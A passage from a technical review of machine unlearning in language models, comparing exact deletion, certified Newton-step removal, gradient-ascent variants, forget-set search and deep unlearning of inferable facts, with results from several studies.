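Here w₀ is the starting weights, η is the learning rate and C is a sum of corrections. The part in brackets is easy to fix, because every gradient in it is computed at the starting weights and the order of the examples doesn't matter. The developer computes one gradient for the unwanted example and adds it back once for each time the model trained on it. The corrections are harder to fix, since they describe how each step changed the gradients of later ones. If the model trains on one example at a time, t − 1 of the largest correction terms involve any given example. Each takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so computing them all takes about as much as training again. Larger batches reduce this computation in proportion to their size, but smaller corrections would remain.

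Thudi and colleagues also found that a common test of unlearning can miss this kind of error. The test, a membership inference attack, predicts whether a particular example was in a model's training data, and Graves and colleagues had used such attacks to evaluate their method. When Thudi and colleagues applied that method in a range of training setups, the attack's score had little correlation with the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights (−0.29 on one set of images and −0.02 on another).

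### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, avoid subtraction by limiting how much of the system each example can affect. Their method, SISA, has four steps:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within each shard, training starts with one slice of the data and adds the others one at a time. The developer saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
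3. To answer a query, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the checkpoint before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

The result is exact, because none of the other models ever trained on the example. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch for eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of images with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, probably because each model had seen too little data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss of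 accuracy to about two points, but SISA can't delete any of the data that model was trained on.

Sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than about three times the number of shards, because more requests than that will usually affect every shard. With a language model, Oda's three pages could also land in three different shards, so her request would mean retraining three models. Each model would have seen only one of the pages, so it might never have learned her birthplace.

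### Replaying the run without the documents

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) keeps a single model and makes its training run repeatable. During training, a program records the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and a code that identifies the examples in a 32-byte record for each small group of examples. A separate file lists the examples in order. The developer also saves checkpoints of the weights and the optimiser's running averages. To delete some pages, the program returns to the latest checkpoint from before the model trained on any of them and repeats the rest of the run with the same settings, replacing each deleted page with a blank that contributes nothing to the loss.

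In the largest test, Abdullah X fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 20,256 records and then deleted 1,013 of them. The replay read from a copy of the data without those records. It matched a separate reference run of the same deletion bit for bit in every parameter, and also matched its optimiser state. The two runs shared most of their code, so this check would miss an error common to both. But it shows that deletion can be exact at this size, at least for fine-tuning on one graphics processor.

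The logs are tiny. For this run they came to 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Computing time is the real cost, because the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. If the model sees m deleted pages once each, at random points in the run, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

Replay repeats, on average, half the run for one page, three quarters for Oda's three pages and 95% for 20 pages. These figures assume a checkpoint from immediately before the first deleted page, and the shares are higher with fewer checkpoints. Replay therefore saves much training only when the deleted pages all come late in the run. A developer could put the pages most likely to attract requests near the end, though *Hubble* found that models retain more of what they see late.

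Developers also have to plan for replay in advance, because its guarantee holds only with the logs, a suitable checkpoint and the same hardware and software. Exact replay of a large pretraining run would be much harder than in these tests, because of the noise that Nadkarni and colleagues attributed to using many processors.

On a smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X compared replay with two other ways of leaving out the same records. One shortened the groups that had contained them, and the other regrouped the remaining records to fill the gaps. All three methods used the same remaining data, but the two alternatives produced different weights from replay. Each result is a reasonable version of "the model trained without these pages", so a developer who promises exact deletion has to specify which one.

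Exact deletion may also change the answers very little. Abdullah X fine-tuned a Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and used exact deletion to remove 400 of them. The scores on those 400 questions hardly changed. The experiment did not measure how well the model knew the answers before fine-tuning, so the model may not have learned much from the deleted examples.

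### A Newton step towards the retrained model

For simple models, a calculation can replace retraining even if the developer kept no logs. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use a Newton step, which estimates where the minimum of a loss lies from its gradient and curvature at the current point. To remove example z from a model with parameters θ̂, they compute

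new parameters = θ̂ + H₋z⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is almost the influence-function shift, except that H₋z is the curvature of the summed loss on the remaining examples only.

In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model's estimate is 4 and the gradient for the 10 is −6. Each remaining number contributes a curvature of 1, so H₋z is 3. The step gives

4 + (−6) / 3 = 2

This is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The influence function gave 2.5 because it included the curvature of the 10 and so divided by 4.

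The step is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. Guo and colleagues show that this holds for least-squares regression in general. With other losses, the curvature changes between the old parameters and the new ones, so the step is slightly inaccurate.

Even a small miss can reveal the deleted data. Suppose one weight in a model stays at zero unless the biography is in the training data. An approximate method might reduce that weight from 0.8 to 0.001, which is very close to the retrained value, but anyone who sees that it isn't zero knows that the model trained on the biography. Guo and colleagues therefore define certified removal in terms of probabilities. For every set T of possible models, it requires

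e^(−ε) ≤ P(the model after removal is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

The two procedures are indistinguishable if ε is 0, and if ε is 1, neither is more than about 2.7 times as likely as the other to produce any given result.

To meet this requirement, the developer adds a random term to the loss when first training the model. The weights then vary randomly by enough to hide the error of the Newton step. Each removal adds to the possible error, and a program tracks an upper bound on the total. When the bound exceeds what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

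| Task | Time to remove data | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| Classifying photographs of scenes | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Reading house numbers | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

The noise reduces accuracy. On the photographs of scenes, a model that could support more than 10,000 removals was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model.

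A second Newton step can greatly reduce the error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studied logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, with the number of parameters growing with the number of examples. The error, measured as the distance from the exact result, shrank in proportion to p^(−0.5) after one step and p^(−1.5) after two, where p is the number of parameters. Multiplying p by 100 would reduce the error 10-fold with one step and 1,000-fold with two.

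All of these results are for linear models. In three of the four tasks in the table, Guo and colleagues removed data only from a linear classifier that took its inputs from a neural network. For the film reviews and scenes, that network had learned from public data that didn't need to be deleted. For the house numbers, they trained the network with differential privacy, which uses noise to limit the effect of any one example. Neither arrangement suits a language model that learned Oda's birthplace during ordinary pretraining, because the fact is somewhere in the network itself.

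Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support losses with more than one minimum, so in a large network the step would face the same problems that Bae and colleagues found with influence functions. A developer could still take the step using EK-FAC or a similar approximation to the curvature. But nobody knows how to calculate a useful upper limit on the error for a large language model, so there is no way to tell how much noise would hide that error.

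### Gradient ascent and how researchers limit it

Without such a guarantee, researchers usually fine-tune the finished model. Continuing to train on the retain set does little, because the model already fits those pages and so their gradients are small. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) examines this in a linear model with 400 parameters and 100 examples, five of which were to be removed. Retraining without those five would change the model, but less than 0.01% of that change lay in directions that the retained examples could affect. A method has to use the forget set to move the model in the other directions.

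Gradient ascent does this by reversing ordinary training:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the gradient fades as the model learns a token, but in gradient ascent it gets stronger as the model forgets. The loss has no upper limit, so the parameters keep moving until the model can no longer write coherently. A common remedy, called gradient difference, also trains on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities, but the loss on the forget set still has no upper limit.

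Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, sets a limit by comparing the model with the original one. For a forget-set answer y, let P(y) be its probability now and P₀(y) its probability before unlearning. The loss is

L = (2/β) · log[1 + (P(y) / P₀(y))^β]

The constant β controls how quickly the push weakens. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

2P(y)^β / [P(y)^β + P₀(y)^β]

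This factor starts at 1. With β set to 1, it falls to 0.67 when the answer is half as likely as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so the model is much less likely to collapse. But NPO measures progress from the original model, so it aims for the same relative reduction whether the model had memorised an answer or barely knew it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as applying the same effort to every example, however hard it is to forget.

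SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. It uses the answer's average probability per token, p̄, which also stops long and short answers from getting very different treatment. Leaving out an optional constant, its loss is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + p̄^β)

SimNPO most strongly lowers the probability of answers that are still likely. Some are likely because the model memorised them, and others because they are so predictable that any model would give them. SimNPO cannot distinguish the two cases, so it could push the probability of an ordinary sentence far below what a retrained model would give it.

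UNDIAL takes the original model's scores for the next token, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the token that actually came next, and fine-tunes the model to match the resulting probabilities. Having a definite target makes training stable, but the choice of amount is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 lowers a probability of 60% to 7%, but lowers a probability of 99% only to 83%. The same amount can therefore suppress a weakly learned fact too much and leave a well-learned one almost intact.

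RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations inside the model. At one chosen layer, let h be the activations now and h₀ the activations before unlearning. RMU minimises

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect other text. The later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the forgotten subject comes up, so the model often writes nonsense about it. A retrained model would write normally and make a reasonable guess. RMU was designed for hazardous subjects and is less suited to removing one fact about a person while keeping the rest.

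Prenkaj and colleagues compared gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO on TOFU with their own method, which suppresses selected neurons without changing the weights. On the larger forget set, the older methods made the model forget as much as theirs did only when they also destroyed much of its usefulness. Prenkaj and colleagues had a stake in their own method doing well, and they used default settings for the older methods, which may not have been the best ones for each model.

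### Fine-tuning towards the retrained model's predictions

All of these fine-tuning methods lack information about how the retrained model would respond to each forgotten example, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. The loss on some forgotten examples should rise a lot after unlearning, while the loss on others should hardly change because similar examples remain in the retain set. When they applied an existing method, SCRUB, to an image classifier, different images reached the right level at different times, and continuing until the slower ones reached it pushed the others too far.

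They first tested what would happen if the targets were known. They trained models without the forget set, recorded those models' outputs as targets, and fine-tuned the original model to match them on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This needed less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch had to run for more than 60% of its full length to do as well on the forget set. Longer fine-tuning rarely made an example worse, because the loss is zero once the model's output matches the target.

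That experiment needs the retrained model, so the practical method, datamodel matching, predicts the outputs instead. A datamodel is a formula that predicts how a model trained on any chosen part of the data would respond to one input x. To build it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a coefficient βᵢ(x) for each training example i. The target for unlearning is then

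target(x) = current output for x − sum of βᵢ(x) over the forget set

Suppose the method worked for language models and the output was the log-odds of "Bergen". If the current value is 0.4, a probability of 60%, and the coefficients are 0.9 for the biography and 0.7 for the news story, the target is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −1.2. Fine-tuning would stop when the probability had fallen to about 23%.

Datamodels also handle duplicate evidence better than scores that remove one document at a time. If either the biography or the news story is enough to teach the birthplace, those scores are zero for both pages. If each random subset contains half the data, the news story is missing from half the subsets, and in those the model learns the birthplace only if the biography is present. Each page gets a coefficient of about half the full effect, so the two add up to the full effect. With more than two such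 pages, the sum would be less than the full effect.

Georgiev and colleagues introduced the KL divergence of margins (KLoM) to measure how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the others. For each image, they recorded the margin in 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained models, then calculated how much the two distributions differed. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical. They scored images from the forget set, the retain set and a set of new images, and reported the 95th percentile as well as the average so that a few badly handled images would show up. A classifier that guesses at random can pass some membership tests because it treats forgotten and new images alike, but it gets a poor KLoM score because a retrained model doesn't guess at random.

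On this measure, datamodel matching came close to full retraining and beat every earlier gradient-based method in the comparison. Several of those methods did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Datamodel matching was least accurate on some images in the retain set, possibly because fine-tuning undid part of the original model's close fit to them.

The experiments used only small image classifiers, one type sorting pictures into ten classes and the other sorting a subset of ImageNet into 17. The reported computation excludes estimating the datamodels, which took between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs. Georgiev and colleagues treat this as a one-time step because the same datamodels work for many different forget sets. Using TRAK instead reduced the computation for the estimates to about a thousandth. The results were worse but still better than those of earlier methods.

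The method would be much harder to apply to language models. It needs a prediction for each output it tries to match, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, compared with a classifier's few labels. Georgiev and colleagues note that even the least compute-intensive attribution methods take about as much compute as training the original model. The targets would also be only as good as the attribution scores, and the best rank correlation that Dagli and colleagues obtained on pretrained language models was below 0.2.

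### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

If influence scores identify the examples behind a behaviour, deleting those examples and retraining should change the behaviour more than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which is declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank a set of fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. After each change, they fine-tuned again from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

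Deletion and double weighting had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and did not reliably work better than the same changes to random examples. Other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses to decline to answer made all four models abstain more, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were clearly larger than those Luo and colleagues got by rewriting random examples.

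They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares the effect of changing the examples that supposedly contributed most to refusal with the effect of making the same changes to random examples. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on two tests, HarmBench and the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. With no examples changed, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench and 0.792 on the WildJailbreak prompts.

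| Change to the examples | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the influential examples did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, the opposite of what their influence scores predicted. Rewriting examples had a much larger effect than deleting them, but it didn't always matter which examples were rewritten. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply was almost as harmful as rewriting influential ones. Rewriting influential examples to refuse worsened the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

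The difference is likely because many other examples teach the same behaviour. Deleting a few leaves the rest in place, while rewriting those few adds evidence against the behaviour. Similarly, *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reduced toxic output by penalising individual tokens instead of only leaving examples out.

The result may not carry over to single facts. Abstention and refusal are broad behaviors that thousands of examples can support, while a model's knowledge of Oda's birthplace depends on three pages. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the sentences behind particular facts eliminated 40% to 46% of the facts the models had learned, so deletion can have a clear effect when the search finds most of the evidence.

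Rewriting also doesn't produce the same model as retraining without Oda's pages. If the developer changes "Bergen" to "Oslo" in the biography, the new model may learn a false birthplace for her. If the developer adds a response that declines to give her birthplace, the model learns to withhold it for Oda in particular, which could reveal that someone asked to have it removed.

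## What happens when the documents to forget must first be found?

Unlearning algorithms need a list of examples to forget, but people who ask for a deletion usually name a fact, a person or a work. The developer must first turn that request into a forget set.

### Requests that name knowledge

Tan and Gong argue that unlearning should accept such requests as they come. People who withdraw consent can sometimes point to their own data, but a regulator is more likely to want a harmful capability removed, and a company that builds products on the model may want to drop a feature it doesn't need. In their example, a fictional car maker retires a car model and asks for it to be removed from CLIP, which matches images with text. The person doing the unlearning can't see CLIP's training images, so they collect new photographs of the car to use as the forget set.

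Requests that name a subject instead of documents are easier to file, but it is harder to judge whether they have been met. The developer has no retrained model to compare with and, by default, is given no retain set, so has to decide what knowledge to protect. If the request is to forget a public figure, it is also unclear whether the model should forget what that person did. There is no accepted way to measure whether knowledge has been removed, and a model that refuses to name something might still recognise it from a description.

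Tan and Gong also draw on psychology to suggest that a model might have more room to learn if it forgot details and kept general concepts, as people do. That is speculative, but the practical argument doesn't depend on it. They still want deletion by document for people who withdraw consent, so Oda could reasonably make both kinds of request.

Either way, most unlearning algorithms train on concrete text. The developer can write new examples, as with the photographs of the car, or look for the originals in the training data.

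### How a song spreads through the training data

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied the second option for songs and books. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg.

They first measured how much of each work appears word for word in a collection of training text:

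coverage at N = words of the work inside a matching run of N or more words / all words of the work

In data from a late stage of training for OLMo 3, an open model, coverage of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" was 94.2% at 5 words and 56.4% at 25 words. The matches came from at least 147 documents, including lyrics pages, a Python file that stored the lyrics, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming answer that used the lyrics as filler text, and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A developer who removed only the lyrics pages would leave most of these documents in place.

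New songs spread quickly too. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a January 2025 web crawl already contained all of its lyrics in runs of 50 words or more.

Some of the matching text is older than the song. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appeared in runs of at least seven words in data collected before the song's release, because it quotes a 1910 poem. Models can also complete parts of a song they have never seen. Two of the models gave high probability to passages of The Weeknd's "Drive", although it came out after their training data was collected, because its chorus repeats almost exactly. A model retrained without a song might therefore still complete some of its lines.

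These counts understate how far a work has spread, because a change of case or spacing breaks a match and paraphrases don't count. They also don't show which documents the model learned from. In the songs and books that Jha and colleagues plotted, the passages a model could reproduce were often those with the most matches, such as choruses and famous quotations. But a chorus is also the most repetitive part of a song, which makes it easier to predict regardless of how many matches it has.

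### From a search to a changed model

CleanSlate then tests the whole process, from a request to a changed model. It cuts each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters and counts a window as extractable if the model, given the first 100 characters, has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 100 exactly. The test covers six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the request named 50 works in which at least 5% of the windows were extractable, except for one model that had only 38 such works.

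Jha and colleagues built forget sets in four ways:

- BM25 searched about 11% of OLMo 3's main pretraining data, taken from sections on subjects such as entertainment and literature.
- BM25 searched the late-stage data.
- An exact-match search of the late-stage data looked for the longest runs of characters shared with the work.
- The last forget set skipped the search and used every window of the target text. This was a stress test, since it trained on the same windows that the researchers later used for scoring.

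They cut the retrieved text into equal-sized windows, at most 128 per work, and ran SimNPO, which lowers the probability of answers that are still likely. The table gives averages over the six models. The last column shows the change in accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books, which the model should still answer correctly.

| Source of the forget set | Fall in extractable windows, target works | Fall in extractable windows, other works | Change in accuracy on factual questions |
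|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 points |
| BM25, late-stage data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 points |
| Exact matches, late-stage data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 points |
| The target text | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 points |

On average, the forget sets found by searching did slightly more damage to other works than to the requested works, but the results varied widely between models. In OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, fewer than 3% of the target windows stopped being extractable. Llama 3.1 8B lost 17% to 29% of its target windows and more than half of its windows from other works. Only OLMo 3 32B lost a clearly larger share of its target windows with every search, 43% to 45% compared with 31% to 36% for other works. Gemma 3 12B also lost more from the targets each time, but by less than three percentage points.

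Using the target text worked on every model but did much more harm. Qwen3's accuracy on the factual questions fell by 21.9 points from about 35%, so the method removed most of the model's knowledge of the works as well as their wording. Llama's score on a test of general reasoning fell by 37.6 points.

The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set meant more training steps. For OLMo 3 32B, the target text gave 67,323 windows and the searches gave 2,737 to 6,381. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because for Llama, 5,787 windows from the exact-match search removed only 19.4% of the target windows, while 8,513 from the target text removed all of them. Many of the windows found by search probably contained little of the song, since a passage that BM25 retrieves from a food review is mostly about food.

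Four of the six models came from other developers, so for those models the searches covered someone else's training data. For the two OLMo models, the searches covered only part of their training data. Searching a model's own training data made no obvious difference, since OLMo 3 7B barely changed while Llama and Gemma changed more.

### The same forget set with other algorithms

To check whether failed searches explained the weak results with SimNPO, Jha and colleagues gave the same forget sets to two other algorithms on three of the models. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own predictions with the correct token's score lowered, and RMU disrupts the activations inside the model. Each cell gives the fall in extractable windows for the target works, then for other works.

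| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, late-stage data | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact matches, late-stage data | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The target text | 100.0% / 84.9% | 100.0% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

Unlearning the searched forget sets with UNDIAL removed nearly all the target windows, so the sets contained enough to suppress the songs. But it also removed about four fifths of the extractable windows from works nobody had asked to suppress.

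Some of the difference between the algorithms comes from their settings. SimNPO made one pass over the forget set and weighted the forgetting part of its loss one-eighth as much as the retaining part. UNDIAL made two passes, weighted the two parts equally, and subtracted 10 from the correct token's score, which lowers a probability of 99% to about 0.5%. A stronger SimNPO setting might have removed more from the targets, and perhaps more from everything else.

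RMU's results varied the most. With forget sets found by search, it had little effect on Qwen3 but cut Llama's average score on six general tests by 38 to 46 points. UNDIAL did little damage to general abilities with the target text and somewhat more with text found by search. Because how well a search method works depends on the algorithm, and vice versa, a developer needs to choose the two together.

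### Why other songs disappeared too

Jha and colleagues suspect that songs share much of their support in the training data because pop lyrics reuse the same idioms and rhymes. Lowering the probability of one chorus would then also lower the probability of others. Their results fit this explanation. When SimNPO used the target text, 99.5% of the extractable windows in other songs stopped being extractable, compared with 66.9% of those in other books. However, each request contained only one or two books on average, so the comparison rests mostly on requests to forget songs.

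The retain set may be another cause. It consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages, which protect the model's ability to write encyclopedia articles but not its ability to recite lyrics. A model trained this way could learn to stop completing songs in general. Adding lyrics from other songs to the retain set would help to show whether this happened.

The target text also included many lyrics that the model couldn't reproduce even before unlearning. For Llama, only 599 of the 8,513 windows were extractable. Suppressing the other 93% removed nothing that counted towards the request. A forget set limited to the extractable windows might do less damage, though it could miss passages that a different prompt would extract.

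A model retrained without the 50 works would still reproduce most of the others, so a method that suppresses four fifths of them is far from the retraining standard.

### Choosing the forget set by influence

Word searches look for text that resembles the request. Influence scores could in principle find the examples that affect the model's answer. At least one group has built forget sets this way and compared them with search. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, start from an unwanted output q and score every fine-tuning example z by the angle between their gradients:

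score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z) / (‖∇L(q)‖ · ‖∇L(z)‖)

RASLIK puts the highest-scoring examples in the forget set and the lowest-scoring ones, whose gradients point away from the unwanted output, in the retain set. It shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It doesn't correct for curvature, so it is close to the simple gradient products that did badly at finding facts in pretraining data.

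One of their tests mixed TOFU's questions about invented authors with 22,000 ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned two open models on the mixture, then tried to remove what the models had learned about the authors. Each cell below gives two scores for how closely the model's answers overlap with reference answers, first on questions about the authors, where lower is better, and then on ordinary instructions, where higher is better. "Correct labels" means the researchers took the forget set from the examples they knew to be about the authors.

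| Model and unlearning method | BM25 | Text embeddings | Influence scores | Correct labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, gradient difference | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.54 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.78 | 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ascent with matched predictions | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| Pythia 2.8B, gradient difference | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
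| Pythia 2.8B, ascent with matched predictions | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.27 |

Influence scores led to more forgetting than BM25 in all four rows, with a small to moderate loss on ordinary instructions. On OLMo 2, though, they were barely better than a search with text embeddings, which needs no gradients.

BM25 did about as badly as choosing at random, which is odd for a method that is good at finding names. This may be because the researchers averaged each example's score over all the queries, so an example that matched one author's name perfectly could rank below one that shared common words with many queries. A separate search for each author would be a fairer test.

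On Pythia, most of the benefit came from the retain set. When Liu and colleagues kept RASLIK's forget set but chose the retain set at random, the overlap for the authors rose from 0.23 to 0.55 with gradient difference and from 0.17 to 0.30 with the other method, both close to BM25's results. The examples to keep may matter as much as the examples to forget, as the Wikipedia passages in CleanSlate also suggest.

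Results on two other datasets were more mixed. In one, OLMo 2 had to forget an invented world, and randomly chosen forget sets performed almost the same as those chosen by influence scores (0.174 against 0.176 on the forgotten material). The results are also quite noisy. Random selection had a retention score of 0.274 in one set of results and 0.202 in another, although both apparently used the same model, data and unlearning method. Several of the differences between methods are smaller than this gap.

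These tests were also much easier than a search for Oda's pages. The material to forget was a large block of similar examples, and the whole collection had only tens of thousands of examples, far fewer than the passages in the TrackStar search. Jha and colleagues say that using influence functions for requests like theirs over trillions of tokens is an open challenge.

### Facts that follow from other facts

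Finding every page that states Oda's birthplace may not be enough, because the model can infer it from the hospital newsletter and what it has learned about the hospital. In 2024, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* measured how often unlearning fails for this kind of reason. Its data covered 100 invented people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For example, if Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, then Wyatt is Camila's child.

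A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, with no fact in it that could be spared. There can be many such sets for one target. In Oda's case, one contains her birthplace and her link to the hospital, and another contains her birthplace and the hospital's location. Recall measures how much of the closest set M the method removed:

recall = largest value, over all minimal sets M, of (facts in M that the model lost) / (facts in M)

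A method that removes only the birthplace has a recall of one half. If recall is below 1, the rules still lead to the answer.

The researchers tested four methods on 55 family relationships, one at a time, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing a single relationship properly could require removing more than ten facts. No method reached an average recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of them once recall had reached 0.8. The methods damaged the models' knowledge of other family relationships more than their knowledge of birth years and jobs.

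Real models don't come with a list of rules and facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* therefore questioned the model itself to find related facts, took into account how confident it was in them, and used a second language model to judge whether they gave the target away. Wang and colleagues turned this kind of search into a way of choosing what to forget. Their method, DUMIC, works in three steps:

1. It asks the model about the subject of the target fact, then about each person or thing in the answer, and so on until it reaches the object of the fact. It also decodes names from the model's inner layers that the answers leave out.
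2. A language model checks whether each chain of facts really supports the target, and DUMIC discards chains containing facts that the model doesn't know.
3. It chooses the facts to remove so that every remaining chain loses at least one link, at the lowest total cost. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.6 that Oda was born at Haukeland hospital and 0.95 that the hospital is in Bergen. Removing either fact breaks the chain, and DUMIC picks the first because its confidence is lower. That is sensible here, but confidence is only a rough guide to how much a fact matters, since a model can have low confidence in something that many people need to know.

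This search doesn't use the training data, so it suits requests that name the knowledge to be forgotten. It takes about 80 seconds per target. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in two open models, with five unlearning methods. The table gives the results for NPO. The first score measures how far unlearning broke the supporting chains, and the second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

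| Forget set | Qwen3.5 27B, chains broken | Qwen3.5 27B, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B, chains broken | Gemma 4 31B, nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Gemma's score in the second row is perfect because the model collapsed. The measure counts a chain as broken whenever the model gets any fact in it wrong, and this model gave none of its earlier answers about nearby facts and scored zero on a reasoning test. DUMIC avoided that collapse but left many of Gemma's chains at least partly intact. It also became less effective with more targets, with its average score across the five methods on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200.

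Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, look for supporting evidence among the training examples instead. One of their examples is a secret plan to buy a company for $850 million. Deleting the sentence that states it may not help if another sentence gives the value of the buyer's largest investment that year. Their method, GraphSU, links fine-tuning examples that share names, relationships or answers, have similar meanings, or have similar gradients. It then spreads a score outwards from the examples in the request:

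r = (1 − ρ) · Pᵀr + ρ · s

Here s gives the starting examples equal scores, P passes each example's score to its neighbours according to the strength of the links, and ρ is the share of the score that returns to the starting examples in each round. The highest-scoring neighbours join the forget set, but the algorithm applies weaker unlearning to them than to the starting examples.

Khan and colleagues measured leakage, the share of test prompts that still produced something very close to the answer the model was meant to forget. When GPT-2 Medium had to forget complete answers from TOFU, leakage was 93.25% with the original examples alone and 46.83% with GraphSU. On PISTOL, a benchmark of interconnected facts, leakage fell from 56.33% to 6.83%. Removing one detail from an answer while keeping the rest was much harder, and leakage on TOFU stayed at 81.67%.

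Most of that improvement disappeared when the questions changed. The prompts in the main tests came from fixed templates. In a further test on TOFU, a language model wrote new questions without seeing the templates, and the gap between GraphSU and the original examples shrank to 12 to 14 points on that test's main measures. On the leakage measure from the first tests, the gap was less than 3 points (93.48% against 96.20%). Khan and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't test the five kinds of link separately, so the results don't show whether the gradients helped.

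GraphSU's definition of an ideal forget set has the same weakness as other scores based on single removals. An extra example belongs in the set if leaving only that example out of training would make the target harder to recover. If Oda's request supplies only the news story, the definition could exclude the biography, because the model would still train on the news story.

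## Can interpretability locate a fact inside the model and remove it?

The methods covered so far all work on text, either training documents or examples written to stand in for them. Someone who has only the model could instead look inside it for whatever produces "Bergen" and change that. The field of interpretability explains a model's outputs by the computations inside it. One of its tasks is localisation, identifying the parameters, neurons or layers that a model's recall of a fact depends on.

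### How causal tracing works

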